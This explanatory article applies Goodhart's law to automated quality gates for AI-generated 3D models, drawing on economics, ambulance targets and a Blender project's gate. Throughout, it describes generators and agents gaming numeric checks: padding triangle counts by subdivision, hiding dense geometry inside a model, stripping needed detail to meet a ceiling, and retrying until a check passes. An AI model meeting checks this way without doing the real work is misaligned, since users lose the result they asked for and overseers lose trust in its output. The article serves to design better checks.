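# Goodhart's law in automated quality control: how AI-generated artefacts meet numeric limits without the intended result

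## What automated quality checks measure, and what Goodhart's law says about them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, and writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, science and machine learning. It also applies to automated quality control. People who generate 3D models, images, programs or text with AI seldom have time to inspect every piece, so they often use a script to accept or reject the output based on numeric limits. An AI system can meet those limits without producing what they wanted.

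### A lantern and the numbers that describe it

Suppose a small game studio asks an AI system for a 3D model of an old storm lantern to hang in a barn. Players have to recognise it as a lantern from across the room. It has to be 30 cm tall in the game's units, not 30 metres. An artist will probably want to bend the handle or swap the glass later, so a person has to be able to edit the surface. The game has to redraw the lantern many times a second along with everything else in the barn, which limits how complex the model can be.

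A script cannot easily check most of this. It can count triangles, materials, megabytes, and defects such as faces with no area. Triangles are the obvious thing to count because the surface of a 3D model, its *mesh*, consists of flat faces, usually triangles, that meet at edges. More triangles allow rounder curves and finer detail but take more computation to draw.

An *artefact* is anything the AI system makes, such as the lantern. The system is the *generator*, whether it is a trained model that outputs a mesh directly or an agent that writes modelling code, runs it and tries again. The *intended result* is what the lantern must be or do for the studio, and a *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as the triangle count. A *check* tests one property automatically, and a *gate* is a set of checks that an artefact must pass. If the studio accepts lanterns of 5,000 to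 10,000 triangles, 5,000 is the *floor* and 10,000 the *ceiling*. A *false pass* is a bad lantern that the gate accepts, and a *false rejection* is a good one that it refuses.

Poly Haven, an online library of 3D assets, publishes standards for the models it accepts, which give a fair idea of how much of an asset's usability a script could test. A script can check some of the rules directly: file names must be in lower case without spaces, textures must have at least 4K resolution, and the mesh must contain no stray vertices, no zero-area faces and no faces with more than four sides. Goodhart's law hardly applies to these rules because each check measures almost exactly what the rule requires. For example, a file name that passes a lower-case check is in lower case.

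Other rules require a person's judgement. Dimensions should be realistic, and Poly Haven tells contributors to check them by importing a human-sized figure for comparison. Where appropriate, the faces should be four-sided and flow in an orderly way, so that another artist can subdivide the surface without ruining it. Every part of the surface must map to an area of the flat image that colours it. These areas normally shouldn't overlap, but leaves and modular pieces may be exceptions.

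Poly Haven wants a model's triangle count to be as low as possible without harming the silhouette when the model fills a 1440p screen. As reference points, it gives roughly 7,000 triangles for a prop of 20 to 60 cm and 15,000 for one of 60 cm to a metre. But it warns that there is "no consistent way to regulate how many triangles to use", because the right number depends on complexity, size and, most often, curvature. A lantern with four flat panes needs far fewer than one with a glass globe. So the studio's minimum of 5,000 triangles will reject some good models from the first day, before any generator has adapted to it.

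### From a remark about money to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the money supply. Their final objective was to control inflation, but each set a target for a more manageable stand-in, the monetary aggregate (one of several ways to total up the money in an economy) that had so far tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted, Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and the turmoil of 1973–74 might have loosened all the relationships somewhat, but he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns came in the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney he remarked that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway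 line", based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

Steele's central point in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999) is that the regularities the law describes are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data are collected. The same applies to the studio's triangle count. Among lanterns modelled by hand, more triangles probably did go with more detail, because modellers have little other reason to add them. The relationship depended on that habit, and a generator may not add triangles only for detail.

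The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell described a similar problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an earlier version of which he presented in Hungary in 1974. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His example was school testing. Test scores may be a good indicator of achievement under ordinary teaching, but once they become the goal of teaching, they indicate less and the teaching suffers. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Campbell noted the problem first and Goodhart came to it independently.

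Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities.

Goodhart's law concerns the relationship between two quantities, and for the lantern it would mean that triangle count stops predicting detail. Campbell's law adds that the lanterns themselves may get worse than they were before anyone counted, because the effort now goes into triangles. Strathern's wording is the easiest to remember and the bluntest, since it drops "tend to" and any hint of degree or mechanism. In *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, the blogger alexwlchan quotes Cat Hicks's view that people mostly mean Campbell's law when they discuss such things. That seems right for generated work, where damage to the product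 matters more than damage to the statistic.

In the same paper, reprinted in a journal in 2011, Campbell credits psychologists with the experience to distinguish degrees of validity "lying between total worthlessness and utter perfection", and with the willingness to use measures critically when they knew them to be biased. Campbell did not conclude that people should give up on numbers. A triangle count is also a biased measure that can be used critically.

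### Four ways for the count and the lantern to part

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms behind the law. They start with a model in which a regulator cares about a goal G but can act only on a metric M, so the regulator picks a minimum threshold c and permits every state in which M ≥ c. For the studio, G is how good the lantern is, M is its triangle count and c is 5,000. They add that several metrics used at once follow similar dynamics, so a gate with many checks does not avoid the problem.

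*Regressional* Goodhart arises when the metric is the goal plus noise, M = G + noise. Selecting for a high M selects for both high G and high noise, so the winners are on average worse than their scores. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a lantern that scores two points above average on M will on average be one point above average on G. A studio that keeps the lantern with the highest count out of fifty gets a fairly detailed one, but less detailed than its count would imply, because some of the surplus comes from a needlessly dense wick. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the discount to apply to the score.

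The harm from noise depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous quality, M and G correlate negatively among the top scores. Mesh generators could plausibly behave like this, because a misplaced loop in a modelling script can produce two million triangles, while no lantern is hundreds of times better than another.

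*Extremal* Goodhart can occur when a measure is pushed beyond the range of the old data. Between one and ten thousand triangles, for example, each addition makes the lantern's glass visibly rounder. At half a million, most triangles are smaller than a pixel, the silhouette no longer changes, and more triangles only slow the game down. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible causes. The fitted rule may have been only roughly right for ordinary lanterns and fail beyond them, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is abrupt.

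*Causal* Goodhart arises when whoever set the target acts on the system instead of only selecting from it. Suppose too many lanterns have too few triangles, so the studio adds a step that splits every triangle into four smaller ones in the same plane. A lantern of 1,800 triangles then has 7,200 and meets the minimum, but its shape is unchanged. The extra triangles are *padding*, material that raises a measured quantity and serves no other purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes the grades. Correlations that come from a common cause mislead in a less obvious way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies optimising a language model against a trained score, gives the example of answer length. Informativeness may make answers both better and longer, so a scoring model can learn to reward length, and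 selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The studio pays a contractor for each accepted lantern, or scores an agent by the same rule. The contractor notices that the script counts every triangle in the file, visible or not, and hides a dense little sphere inside the fuel tank. No earlier lantern had contained hidden geometry, so nobody at the studio had considered that it could affect the count. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this structure, in which the agent finds and increases a cause of the metric that the regulator had either never observed or assumed was constant. They call it a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected to see no adversarial Goodhart because it judged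 its 2022 models too weak for such strategies, but it warned that later systems might manage them.

The boundaries between the variants are loose. The same padded lantern is a causal case if the studio padded it and an adversarial one if the contractor did, and Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about the teacher in their example. The regressional variant also may not deserve Goodhart's name, since the central banks saw a relationship collapse, while here the relationship holds and the results are only disappointing.

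### Where the pressure comes from

All four variants need some pressure towards the number. With AI generators it arrives by three routes, which can run together.

A developer can train the generator on its score, rewarding lanterns that pass so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. The floor then shapes the lanterns that later users get, even if those users have never heard of it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish two gaps in this process. The first, misspecification, is between what the developer intended and the objective, which is only a proxy for it. The second is between the objective and what the trained model does, because limited capacity, finite data and training that stops short of the optimum prevent the model from satisfying the objective completely. They argue that either gap can end in a Goodhart failure under strong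 enough optimisation. The difference still matters to someone with a particular lantern, because the generator has fallen short of its objective if the lantern misses the floor, but has met the wrong objective if the lantern reaches it with hidden triangles.

Pressure can also build up inside a single job, without any training or change to the AI model's parameters. An agent writes modelling code, runs the gate, reads in the error message that the lantern has 4,112 triangles and needs 5,000, and revises the code until it passes. Much therefore depends on whether a check is *visible*, meaning the generator can see its content or result while working, or *held back*, meaning it runs only afterwards and out of the generator's sight.

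On the remaining route, the generator receives no information about the check. A person generates a hundred lanterns and keeps the ones that pass. This is selection without intervention, the basic model Manheim and Garrabrant start from, and it is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Suppose a glitch sometimes writes the whole surface twice, with one copy exactly on top of the other, which doubles the triangle count. Four of the hundred lanterns have this glitch. Twenty lanterns meet the minimum triangle count, including all four doubled ones. Selection has unintentionally raised the share of doubled lanterns from 4% to 20%.

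For this reason, *gaming* here means meeting a check without delivering the intended result, whether or not the system represents what it does as cheating. The contractor with the hidden sphere is gaming the floor. A glitch also counts as gaming when a person keeps its output because it passes. That person may not be neutral. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target like to show that they met it, and may hold back when they notice manipulation.

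The pull of the proxy gets stronger as people look at the real thing less often. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, work this out for scientific authors. An author puts a share e of one unit of effort into sound work and the rest, 1 − e, into looking good. Reviewers verify a paper properly with probability q and otherwise go by appearances, so the author's payoff is

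f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f is the return on sound work, which rises ever more slowly, and γ is the effectiveness of polish. As q falls, the best choice of e falls with it, and once (1 − q)γ reaches f′(0), the return on the very first bit of sound work, the best choice is to do none. It is a stylised model and not a measurement, but it carries over easily. If the studio opens one lantern in fifty inside the game, the count alone decides the other forty-nine. Replacing the count with a *judge model*, an AI model that scores an artefact, usually against written criteria called a *rubric*, does not remove the problem. You and colleagues point to an experiment at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference in which an AI checklist assistant improved authors' compliance and yet was open to gaming with fabricated justifications.

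A bad lantern can also pass simply because the gate doesn't check for its fault. Suppose the generator misplaces the handle, leaving it two centimetres clear of the body, and the gate has no check for loose parts. This is a false pass, like the doubled lantern, but the floating handle did not help the lantern pass, and the studio would have had as many floating handles without the gate. The remedy for a bad artefact therefore depends on whether its fault helped it pass. If it did not, the studio can add a check for loose parts, then carry out a *known-bad test*, which means running the check on the lantern with the floating handle to confirm that the check rejects it. If the fault did help, as with the doubled lantern, a known-bad test shows only that the new check catches that one route to a pass, and the pressure on the triangle count remains.

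One lantern is not always enough to tell which case applies. When the pressure comes from a person keeping what passes, the studio can compare the fault's frequency among all generated lanterns with its frequency among those that passed. This comparison fails with training or retries, because the pressure has already shaped everything the generator makes. The studio then needs lanterns from before anyone set the floor.

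## How floors and ceilings are met without the intended result

The studio's gate sets the generator a mathematical problem. For a lantern a, let m₁(a), m₂(a) and so on be the quantities the script measures, such as triangles, megabytes and zero-area faces. Each may have a floor Lᵢ, a ceiling Uᵢ or both. Let cost(a) be whatever it takes the generator to arrive at a. If the only pressure on the generator is to pass, its problem is to

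minimise cost(a) subject to Lᵢ ≤ mᵢ(a) ≤ Uᵢ for every i.

None of this takes the lantern's quality into account. The studio chose the limits with a good lantern in mind, but the same numbers would give the same answer if it had wanted a 30 cm teapot.

The meaning of "cost" depends on where the pressure comes from. For an agent that writes code and retries, it is roughly the work needed to turn the current draft into one that passes. If a person generates a hundred lanterns and keeps the ones that pass, it is the number of attempts needed to get a given kind of lantern, so the lowest-cost passing lantern is the most common kind that passes. No real generator solves the problem exactly. A model trained on human work may well put a proper wick in its lantern because most lanterns it learned from had one, even if the gate doesn't check for it. The formula is therefore a better guide to how results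 drift under pressure than to what any single lantern will look like.

### When a floor works

Suppose a draft lantern has 1,800 triangles and the floor is 5,000. The generator has several ways to add the missing 3,200. One unit of effort spent on method j adds tⱼ triangles and changes the lantern's quality by qⱼ. The cheapest plan puts all the effort into the method with the largest t, call it method k, and the quality then changes by

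3,200 × qₖ / tₖ.

The floor improves the lantern only if qₖ is positive, which means that the cheapest way to raise the count must also raise quality. It makes no difference how much good the other methods would have done. If a line of modelling code for the wire guard or the air vents adds 40 triangles of visible detail, the generator needs 80 such lines. A single line that splits every triangle into four adds 5,400 at once and no detail at all. (Splitting overshoots the floor, which the formula ignores, but it is still far cheaper.)

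Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the general condition for any number of measures. They define the substitutability of the work the evaluator wants, κ, as the least effort, spent on anything, that would raise every measured quantity by at least as much as one unit of that work. κ can't exceed 1, because one unit of the work itself is always enough. If κ is below 1, an agent that optimises will do none of the wanted work under any scoring rule that rewards higher measurements. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the measurements will make the agent do only the wanted work. When triangle count is the only measure, κ for the lantern's visible detail is at most 40/5,400, or about 0.007.

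"At most" is needed because Kleinberg and Raghavan assume an evaluator who knows every action open to the agent and how each one affects the measurements, which the studio doesn't. It may think of splitting triangles but not of hiding a dense sphere in the fuel tank. Any method missing from the studio's list can only lower the true κ, so a floor that the studio calculates to be safe may not be.

### Padding a box, stripping a chair

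A plain box has six rectangular sides, or 12 triangles. Splitting each triangle into four, with the new corners on the original flat sides, raises the count to 48, and n rounds of splitting give 12 × 4ⁿ triangles. Four rounds give 3,072, which meets a 3,000-triangle floor, but the box looks exactly the same. It is also slightly worse, because it takes longer to draw and an artist who wants to move one side has to select hundreds of triangles.

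A ceiling above the floor makes the limits only slightly harder to meet. With the studio's limits of 5,000 and 10,000 triangles, four rounds leave the box too low, at 3,072, and a fifth takes it too high, to 12,288. The generator can reach exactly 5,000 with one extra step after the fourth round. It adds a point in the middle of 964 of the triangles, which divides each of them into three and so adds two to the count each time.

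An easy way to meet a ceiling is *stripping*, which lowers the measured quantity by removing material that the user needs. The derivation for floors applies with the signs reversed. A ceiling improves an artefact only if waste is the easiest thing to remove.

*Your first retopo prompt and the triangle budget*, a lesson from an online course on directing AI agents in the modelling program Blender, describes a user who asks for an office chair to be made "low-poly" (with few polygons) but gives no number. The agent runs Blender's Decimate tool at a setting of 0.1, which keeps about a tenth of the triangles, and the chair comes down to 1,400. The edge of the seat is now jagged, the round base has become a hexagon and the armrests have caved in, while the underside of the seat, which no player will see, still has dense geometry. A second prompt sets a ceiling of 3,000 triangles, asks the agent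 to preserve the outline and tells it to delete hidden faces first. The resulting chair has 2,840 triangles, a round base and a clean outline, and the agent has removed 600 faces from the underside.

Both chairs pass a 3,000-triangle ceiling, the ruined one by a much wider margin. The lesson repeats the exercise with a barrel. The first version has 900 triangles and an octagonal rim, and the second, made under a ceiling of 1,200, has 1,150 triangles and a round rim. The ceiling alone would accept either. These teaching examples don't measure how often an agent ruins an outline, but they show that the repair came mostly from the instruction to keep the outline, which a triangle count cannot test, and very little from the ceiling. The lesson therefore tells students to compare the outlines of the old and new models from the player's camera as well as checking the count.

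When an agent is told to delete hidden faces to lower a count, the removal isn't stripping in the sense used here, because nobody needed the faces. Whether a removal counts as stripping depends on what the chair is for, which a script can't determine from the total alone.

### Prohibitions with nothing to prohibit

A ceiling of zero is a prohibition, such as "no stray vertices" or "no zero-area faces". Prohibitions are especially easy to meet, because an empty file meets every one the studio can write. "No face has zero area" is a statement about every face in the file, and any statement about every member of an empty set is true, which logicians call vacuous truth. An empty file also meets every other ceiling.

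Less extreme cases are easier to miss. A check for overlapping areas in the flat image that colours the lantern may pass a lantern with no such image. Similarly, a check for failing tests may pass a program that has no tests. Both checks run correctly and find nothing wrong because there is nothing to examine.

In *I Tested Higgsfield's Minecraft Prompt-to-Build. It Generates Shapes, Not Scenes*, Guo tests a tool that turns a written prompt into a structure in the block-building game Minecraft. One of the eight prompts asked for a small base, 8 blocks by 8, with no glass, lava, water or redstone (the game's wiring material). The tool produced a giant purple and orange slab. One orange band looked like lava, so Guo inspected a block in it with the game's debug display and found orange concrete, with no fluid present. According to Guo, the tool generates a 3D shape and then picks solid blocks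 to match its colours, so it never places fluids, whatever the prompt says. The slab therefore met the ban on lava even though the tool had not followed it.

Guo inferred this mechanism from the tool's behaviour, without inspecting the software, and ran each prompt once. A prompt asking for a lava pool would also have been useful, because if the tool can't produce lava on request, it would comply with a ban on lava whether or not it had processed the instruction.

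The ban on lava worked in that the build contained none, although the build was not a base. It is a mistake to infer more from this pass, for example that the tool takes account of prohibitions and will follow the next one. The tool might have broken a ban on concrete.

An output can also include a requested feature for reasons unrelated to the request. The best result in the session was a castle gatehouse with a gate that players could walk through, as the prompt had asked. Guo, in *Generative AI Builds Shapes, Not Games*, attributes this to the usual shape of gatehouses, not to the tool checking the opening. The same tool built a cottage without a door, although the prompt specified one on the south side.

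A simple partial remedy for a prohibition is to pair it with a floor on whatever it applies to. For example, the lantern must have at least one colour image, and no areas on it may overlap. The added floor can still be met by padding, like any other.

### Why results gather at the limit

Once a generator meets a threshold, it gains nothing by improving further, whereas a score to be maximised rewards every improvement. The two therefore affect a generator differently even when they use the same measurement.

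Researchers have modelled how people respond to a classifier when they can change what it measures, as when loan applicants adjust what a bank sees. People already above the cut-off have no reason to change, while those below it will change just enough to reach it if passing is worth at least the effort, and otherwise won't change at all. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) writes this as a formula in which only people in a band just below the cut-off change, and all of them end exactly at it.

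For the studio, suppose each retry adds 300 triangles and the agent gives up after ten. Retries can then bring a lantern up to the 5,000-triangle floor only if it starts with at least 2,000. The agent abandons a lantern with 1,500 triangles, although it may have been the prettiest of the batch. A lantern with 4,800 gets a single retry, and one with 6,000 passes without any, even if its handle is crooked.

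Artefacts just short of the floor probably deserve the most suspicion. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who can choose between genuine improvement, which always works but takes more effort, and manipulation, which takes less but may fail. In every type of equilibrium the paper finds, agents close to the threshold manipulate, though some further away improve when the effort required is low enough.

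Whether a threshold works better than a score depends on the proxy. If the studio paid by the triangle, padding would have no natural end, and the extremal effects that Manheim and Garrabrant describe would follow. With a floor, padding stops at about 5,000 triangles. A threshold therefore limits the damage from a bad proxy, but if the proxy is good, real improvement stops at the threshold too.

The best evidence on thresholds comes from English ambulance services. From 1996 they had a target of reaching 75% of calls about immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The government then made the target a key part of published star ratings, and managers could lose their jobs over a poor rating. By the end of 2002–03 even the worst service was reaching nearly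 70%.

This ambulance target has two thresholds, eight minutes for a call and 75% for a service, and there are signs that results clustered at both. The health inspectorate found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses declined unevenly as response time increased. Altered records could show a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. Bevan and Hood conclude that services sought to meet the 75% threshold but not exceed it. There were strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where an ambulance could reach more people within eight minutes. Rural patients would then have waited longer so that the service could reach 75%.

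The eight-minute target for ambulance responses has no special medical significance. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) cites a study of Scottish cardiac arrests in which 6% of the patients reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The study estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%, and the general finding was that quicker is better. A patient benefits if an ambulance takes five minutes instead of seven, but the service's score doesn't change. Inspectors heard a common view that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the patient was saved.

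At least some of the improvement appears to have been real. The inspectorate estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's figures by at most 6%, whereas Bevan and Hamblin put the gains since 1999 at up to 20%. The number of services that met the target rose from 3 of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. For less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, only one service reached the same standard in any of those years. So the target seems to have made many ambulances faster, but only for the calls it covered. Some services must have been able to raise their figures through better staffing and more vehicles, and for them the floor worked roughly as its designers had hoped.

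The 6% covers only altered times. Services also had discretion over which calls to class as life-threatening, and according to Bevan and Hood the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Nobody can say how much of that spread was gaming, since the inspectors found hard evidence of reclassification in only one case. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a national review later changed the limit to seven minutes and measured the time until the right vehicle arrived, whereas previously the arrival of a paramedic on a motorbike could count as the response.

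Crowding at a cut-off is not always visible. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that sharp jumps can arise there when people know the rule perfectly and have perfect control over the measurement. Teachers who graded New York's high-school exit exams were in that position, and they raised scores to just above the pass marks until reforms largely removed the opportunity. Borrowers were not in that position, and a 2003 set of American credit scores showed no jump at 620, a common cut-off for the better class of loan.

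An agent that reads its triangle count after every run is much like the teachers, while a generator that makes one lantern and gets no feedback is closer to the borrowers. Coarse tools also make clustering at the limit harder to detect, since repeated splitting takes the box to 3,072 triangles rather than 3,000. A cluster of results just above a limit is therefore worth investigating, but a smooth spread doesn't show that the generator met the limit as intended.

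### Several limits at once

The obvious response to padding is to measure more things. An extra limit can only shrink the set of artefacts that pass, and it changes the output only if it rules out the artefact that takes the least effort to produce. The generator then has to find one that takes more effort.

Adding more checks often doesn't change the result. Suppose a generator submits a box as a lantern, with the faces split to raise the triangle count. If the box is 30 cm high and has one material, 5,000 triangles, no stray vertices, no zero-area faces, no faces with more than four sides and a small file size, it passes seven or eight checks that the studio might reasonably run on a lantern. Further floors on vertices or file size would achieve very little, because splitting the faces raises those too. A limit aimed at the box itself, such as one on right-angled edges, would at least force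 the generator to meet the limits some other way.

More limits can make honest work the best strategy, which is better than just blocking a particular trick. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Either score alone would therefore favour dishonesty, but Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a grade that weights the two suitably will make the student study full-time.

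They work with a weighted grade, but pass marks can have the same effect:

| Pass mark, test | Pass mark, homework | Study only | Shortcuts only | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | none | 6 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours of cheating |
| 12 | 12 | 6 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours of study |
| 12 | 6 | 6 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours of study and 2 of cheating |

With two equal pass marks, honest work takes the least time, because an hour of study counts towards both marks and an hour of cheating counts towards only one. With unequal marks, the student studies until the homework passes, then cheats to get the remaining points on the test. Honest work also loses its advantage if the shortcuts are fast enough. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour instead of 3, the student could use them to reach both pass marks of 12 in 4.8 hours and would have no reason to study.

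The lantern looks more like this last case. Splitting triangles takes so little effort that the triangle floor does almost nothing to compel real modelling. A second measure would therefore have to be almost impossible to raise except by real modelling, and if the studio had such a measure, it would hardly need the floor.

Some kinds of quality do not affect any of the measurements. Suppose an artist wants the faces around the handle laid out in orderly loops, so that the handle bends cleanly, but the script checks only the triangle count, material count and file size. Orderly loops do not raise any of these, so no combination of limits on them will steer the generator towards such a layout. Bevan and Hood draw a similar conclusion from a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion if they leave out important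 parts of the job.

An extra limit can be worth having even if honest work still isn't the easiest way to meet the limits. The ambulance services had a second key target, to reach 95% of the same life-threatening calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones. This target didn't reward a five-minute response over an eight-minute one, and it set no time limit for up to one call in twenty. But it restricted how many patients a service could leave waiting for a very long time in order to reach the others within eight minutes. The studio could likewise use a ceiling on file size to keep the worst padding out of the game, without expecting it to improve the lanterns.

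Every added limit also causes false rejections. If the 5,000-triangle floor rejects a good flat-paned lantern, the generator can add unneeded triangles until it passes, which makes the lantern worse.

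## Setting and testing thresholds: a quality gate for 3D models

On 24 July 2026 a small open-source project merged a new quality gate for its 3D models. Two models had passed every earlier gate but still looked like placeholders, the rough shapes, often just a few boxes, that stand in for a finished model. The project adopted three new checks, dropped three others because good models failed them, and surveyed how many of its existing examples would pass.

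The project is TMHSDigital's *Blender Developer Tools*, a collection of instructions and sample code for people writing Python programs for Blender. It dates from late April 2026, and a listing from its first days shows no stars or forks, which are rough signs of outside interest on GitHub. Much of the material is for AI coding assistants. TMHSDigital requires a guidance file for AI agents in every repository and wants its standards written so that an agent can apply them without guessing.

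An AI agent may therefore have built the two placeholder-like models, but a person could also have made them, with or without an agent's help. So the case is better evidence about how to calibrate a check than about how generators respond to one.

The same project also deals with rules that need no calibration. One of its instruction files, which SkillsMP's *addon-scaffolding* reproduces, covers the form that describes a Blender add-on. Blender's own validator rejects the add-on's tagline if it is longer than 64 characters or ends with a full stop. Another field gives the oldest version of Blender that the add-on supports. The file warns against entering 5.0.0 there without a reason, because this cuts off everyone on the long-term-support version 4.5 "with no warning". Such an entry is correctly formatted but wrong for the users. A placeholder-like model is a problem of this second kind,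 and the project had to find something measurable that would reveal it.

### The three checks

The gate rejects names that Blender assigns by default, such as Cube or Cylinder.001. It requires a model made of several parts to have at least two materials, the sets of properties that make a surface look like brass or glass. At most 75% of a model's edges may be right-angle edges, where two faces meet at 90 degrees, as they do on every edge of an unmodified box.

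Part names matter to whoever edits a model, though they don't affect how it looks. An artist who wants to bend the lantern's handle can find a part called "handle" much faster than one called "Cylinder.003". The model checker in Bohemia Interactive's *Enfusion Blender Tools*, made for the game Arma Reforger, reports problems with naming conventions as well as faults in the mesh.

The limit on right angles has some support in professional practice. Manufactured objects rarely have perfectly sharp edges, and modellers imitate this with a *bevel*, a narrow sloping face that replaces the edge and catches the light. Poly Haven lets contributors fake most small details with a normal map, an image that changes how light appears to fall on a flat surface, but it wants most bevels built into the model itself. A model full of right angles probably has no bevels, so the share of right-angle edges is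 a plausible proxy for lack of finish.

All three checks look for signs of neglect. Someone who stops work at the box stage usually hasn't renamed the boxes, coloured them or softened their edges, so these signs tend to appear together in unfinished models. Stopping early is their common cause, and removing the signs doesn't finish the model.

### The measures that good models failed

Suppose a higher value of some measurement suggests a worse model. A ceiling U sorts a set of examples correctly only if

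highest value among the good models ≤ U < lowest value among the bad models.

If a good model scores as high as a bad one, no such U exists. Any ceiling will either reject a good model or accept a bad one, and adjusting it only changes which error occurs. The project had this problem with part count, silhouette compactness and dominant-material share.

A minimum part count is based on the assumption that finished models have more parts than unfinished ones. But a good vase has only one part and would fail the check, while a heap of twenty boxes would pass.

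Compactness measures how short a shape's outline is relative to its area. A common formula is 4πA/P², where A is the area of the silhouette and P is the length of its outline. A circle scores 1, a square about 0.79, and a shape with many projections much less. A quality gate could set a maximum compactness to reject placeholder boxes, which have compact silhouettes. However, any maximum low enough to reject a box would also reject good models of a school globe, a dinner plate seen from above and a cannonball, because they score higher than the box.

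Dominant-material share is the fraction of the surface that the most common material covers. It is equally high for a grey placeholder, an anvil and a bronze bust. The check for two materials is less strict. An iron gate with a small brass latch would fail a strict ceiling on dominant-material share, but it passes this check because it has two materials. A one-piece bust also passes, because the check applies only to models with several parts. The weaker check should therefore reject fewer good models, but a generator can pass it by giving one small part a slightly different grey.

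Dropping the three candidates was sensible for a gate that decides automatically. They could still help choose which models a person should look at first, since checking an anvil flagged for its single material takes only a few seconds.

There is a statistical reason to be careful with the survivors too. Suppose the studio has two bad lanterns and four good ones, and it tries a measurement that has nothing to do with quality. There are 15 ways to choose two lanterns from six, so the two bad ones have a 1 in 15 chance of getting the two highest values, in which case the measurement appears to work perfectly. If the studio tries six unrelated measurements, the chance that at least one of them does this is

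1 − (14/15)⁶ ≈ 0.34,

assuming they are independent. The right-angle check has a reason behind it besides its fit to a few examples, which makes a coincidence less likely. But a threshold that sorts the models used to set it has passed a very easy test, and the studio needs other lanterns to find out whether it works.

### Known-bad tests

A check that never rejects anything produces the same reports as a working check on a collection without faults. The project therefore tested its gate on models known to be faulty, and the two models that had prompted the work were obvious candidates.

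A model with several faults makes a poor test of any single check. If a placeholder has default names, one material and only right angles, the gate will reject it even if two of the three checks are broken. A better test starts with a model that passes and introduces one fault at a time. Renaming the lantern's handle to Cylinder.003 should make only the name check fail. Restoring the name and giving every part the same material should make only the material check fail.

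The gate also needs a test exactly at the limit. An untouched box has 12 edges, all right angles. A cylinder with 12 sides and flat ends has 36 edges, and the 24 around its two rims are right angles. Together they have 36 right-angle edges out of 48, exactly 75%. A gate that accepts "at most 75%" should pass this pair. If it doesn't, the code probably uses "less than" instead of "at most".

A script can also measure the wrong geometry in Blender. A modeller can add a bevel as a *modifier*, an effect that Blender displays without changing the stored mesh. A script that reads the stored mesh of a bevelled box finds right angles at all 12 edges, but the user sees none. According to SkillsMP's summary, assistants following another of the project's instruction files should read the geometry "the user sees" for this sort of reason. A known-bad test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the script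 would still reject plain boxes. The studio would need a known-good test, with a model that uses modifiers and should pass.

The refusal also has to reach whatever accepts or rejects the model. Scripts that measure many models usually run Blender without its window. Blender then reports success to the program that started it even if the Python script crashed, unless the user has set an option to change this. A crashed check can therefore count as a pass. Bohemia Interactive's checker has a milder version of the problem. It reports only the issues that the user has selected, so an empty report may mean that nobody selected the relevant one. A known-bad model should go through the whole process, from the folder where the generator leaves its files to the final decision, because calling the checking function directly would miss both problems.

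### Forty-two examples and fourteen exemptions

The project surveyed 42 of its examples. Of these, 26 passed, 14 fell below the new standard, and the gate did not apply to 2. Recording "not applicable" separately is good practice because it avoids counting examples as passes when the gate doesn't apply to them.

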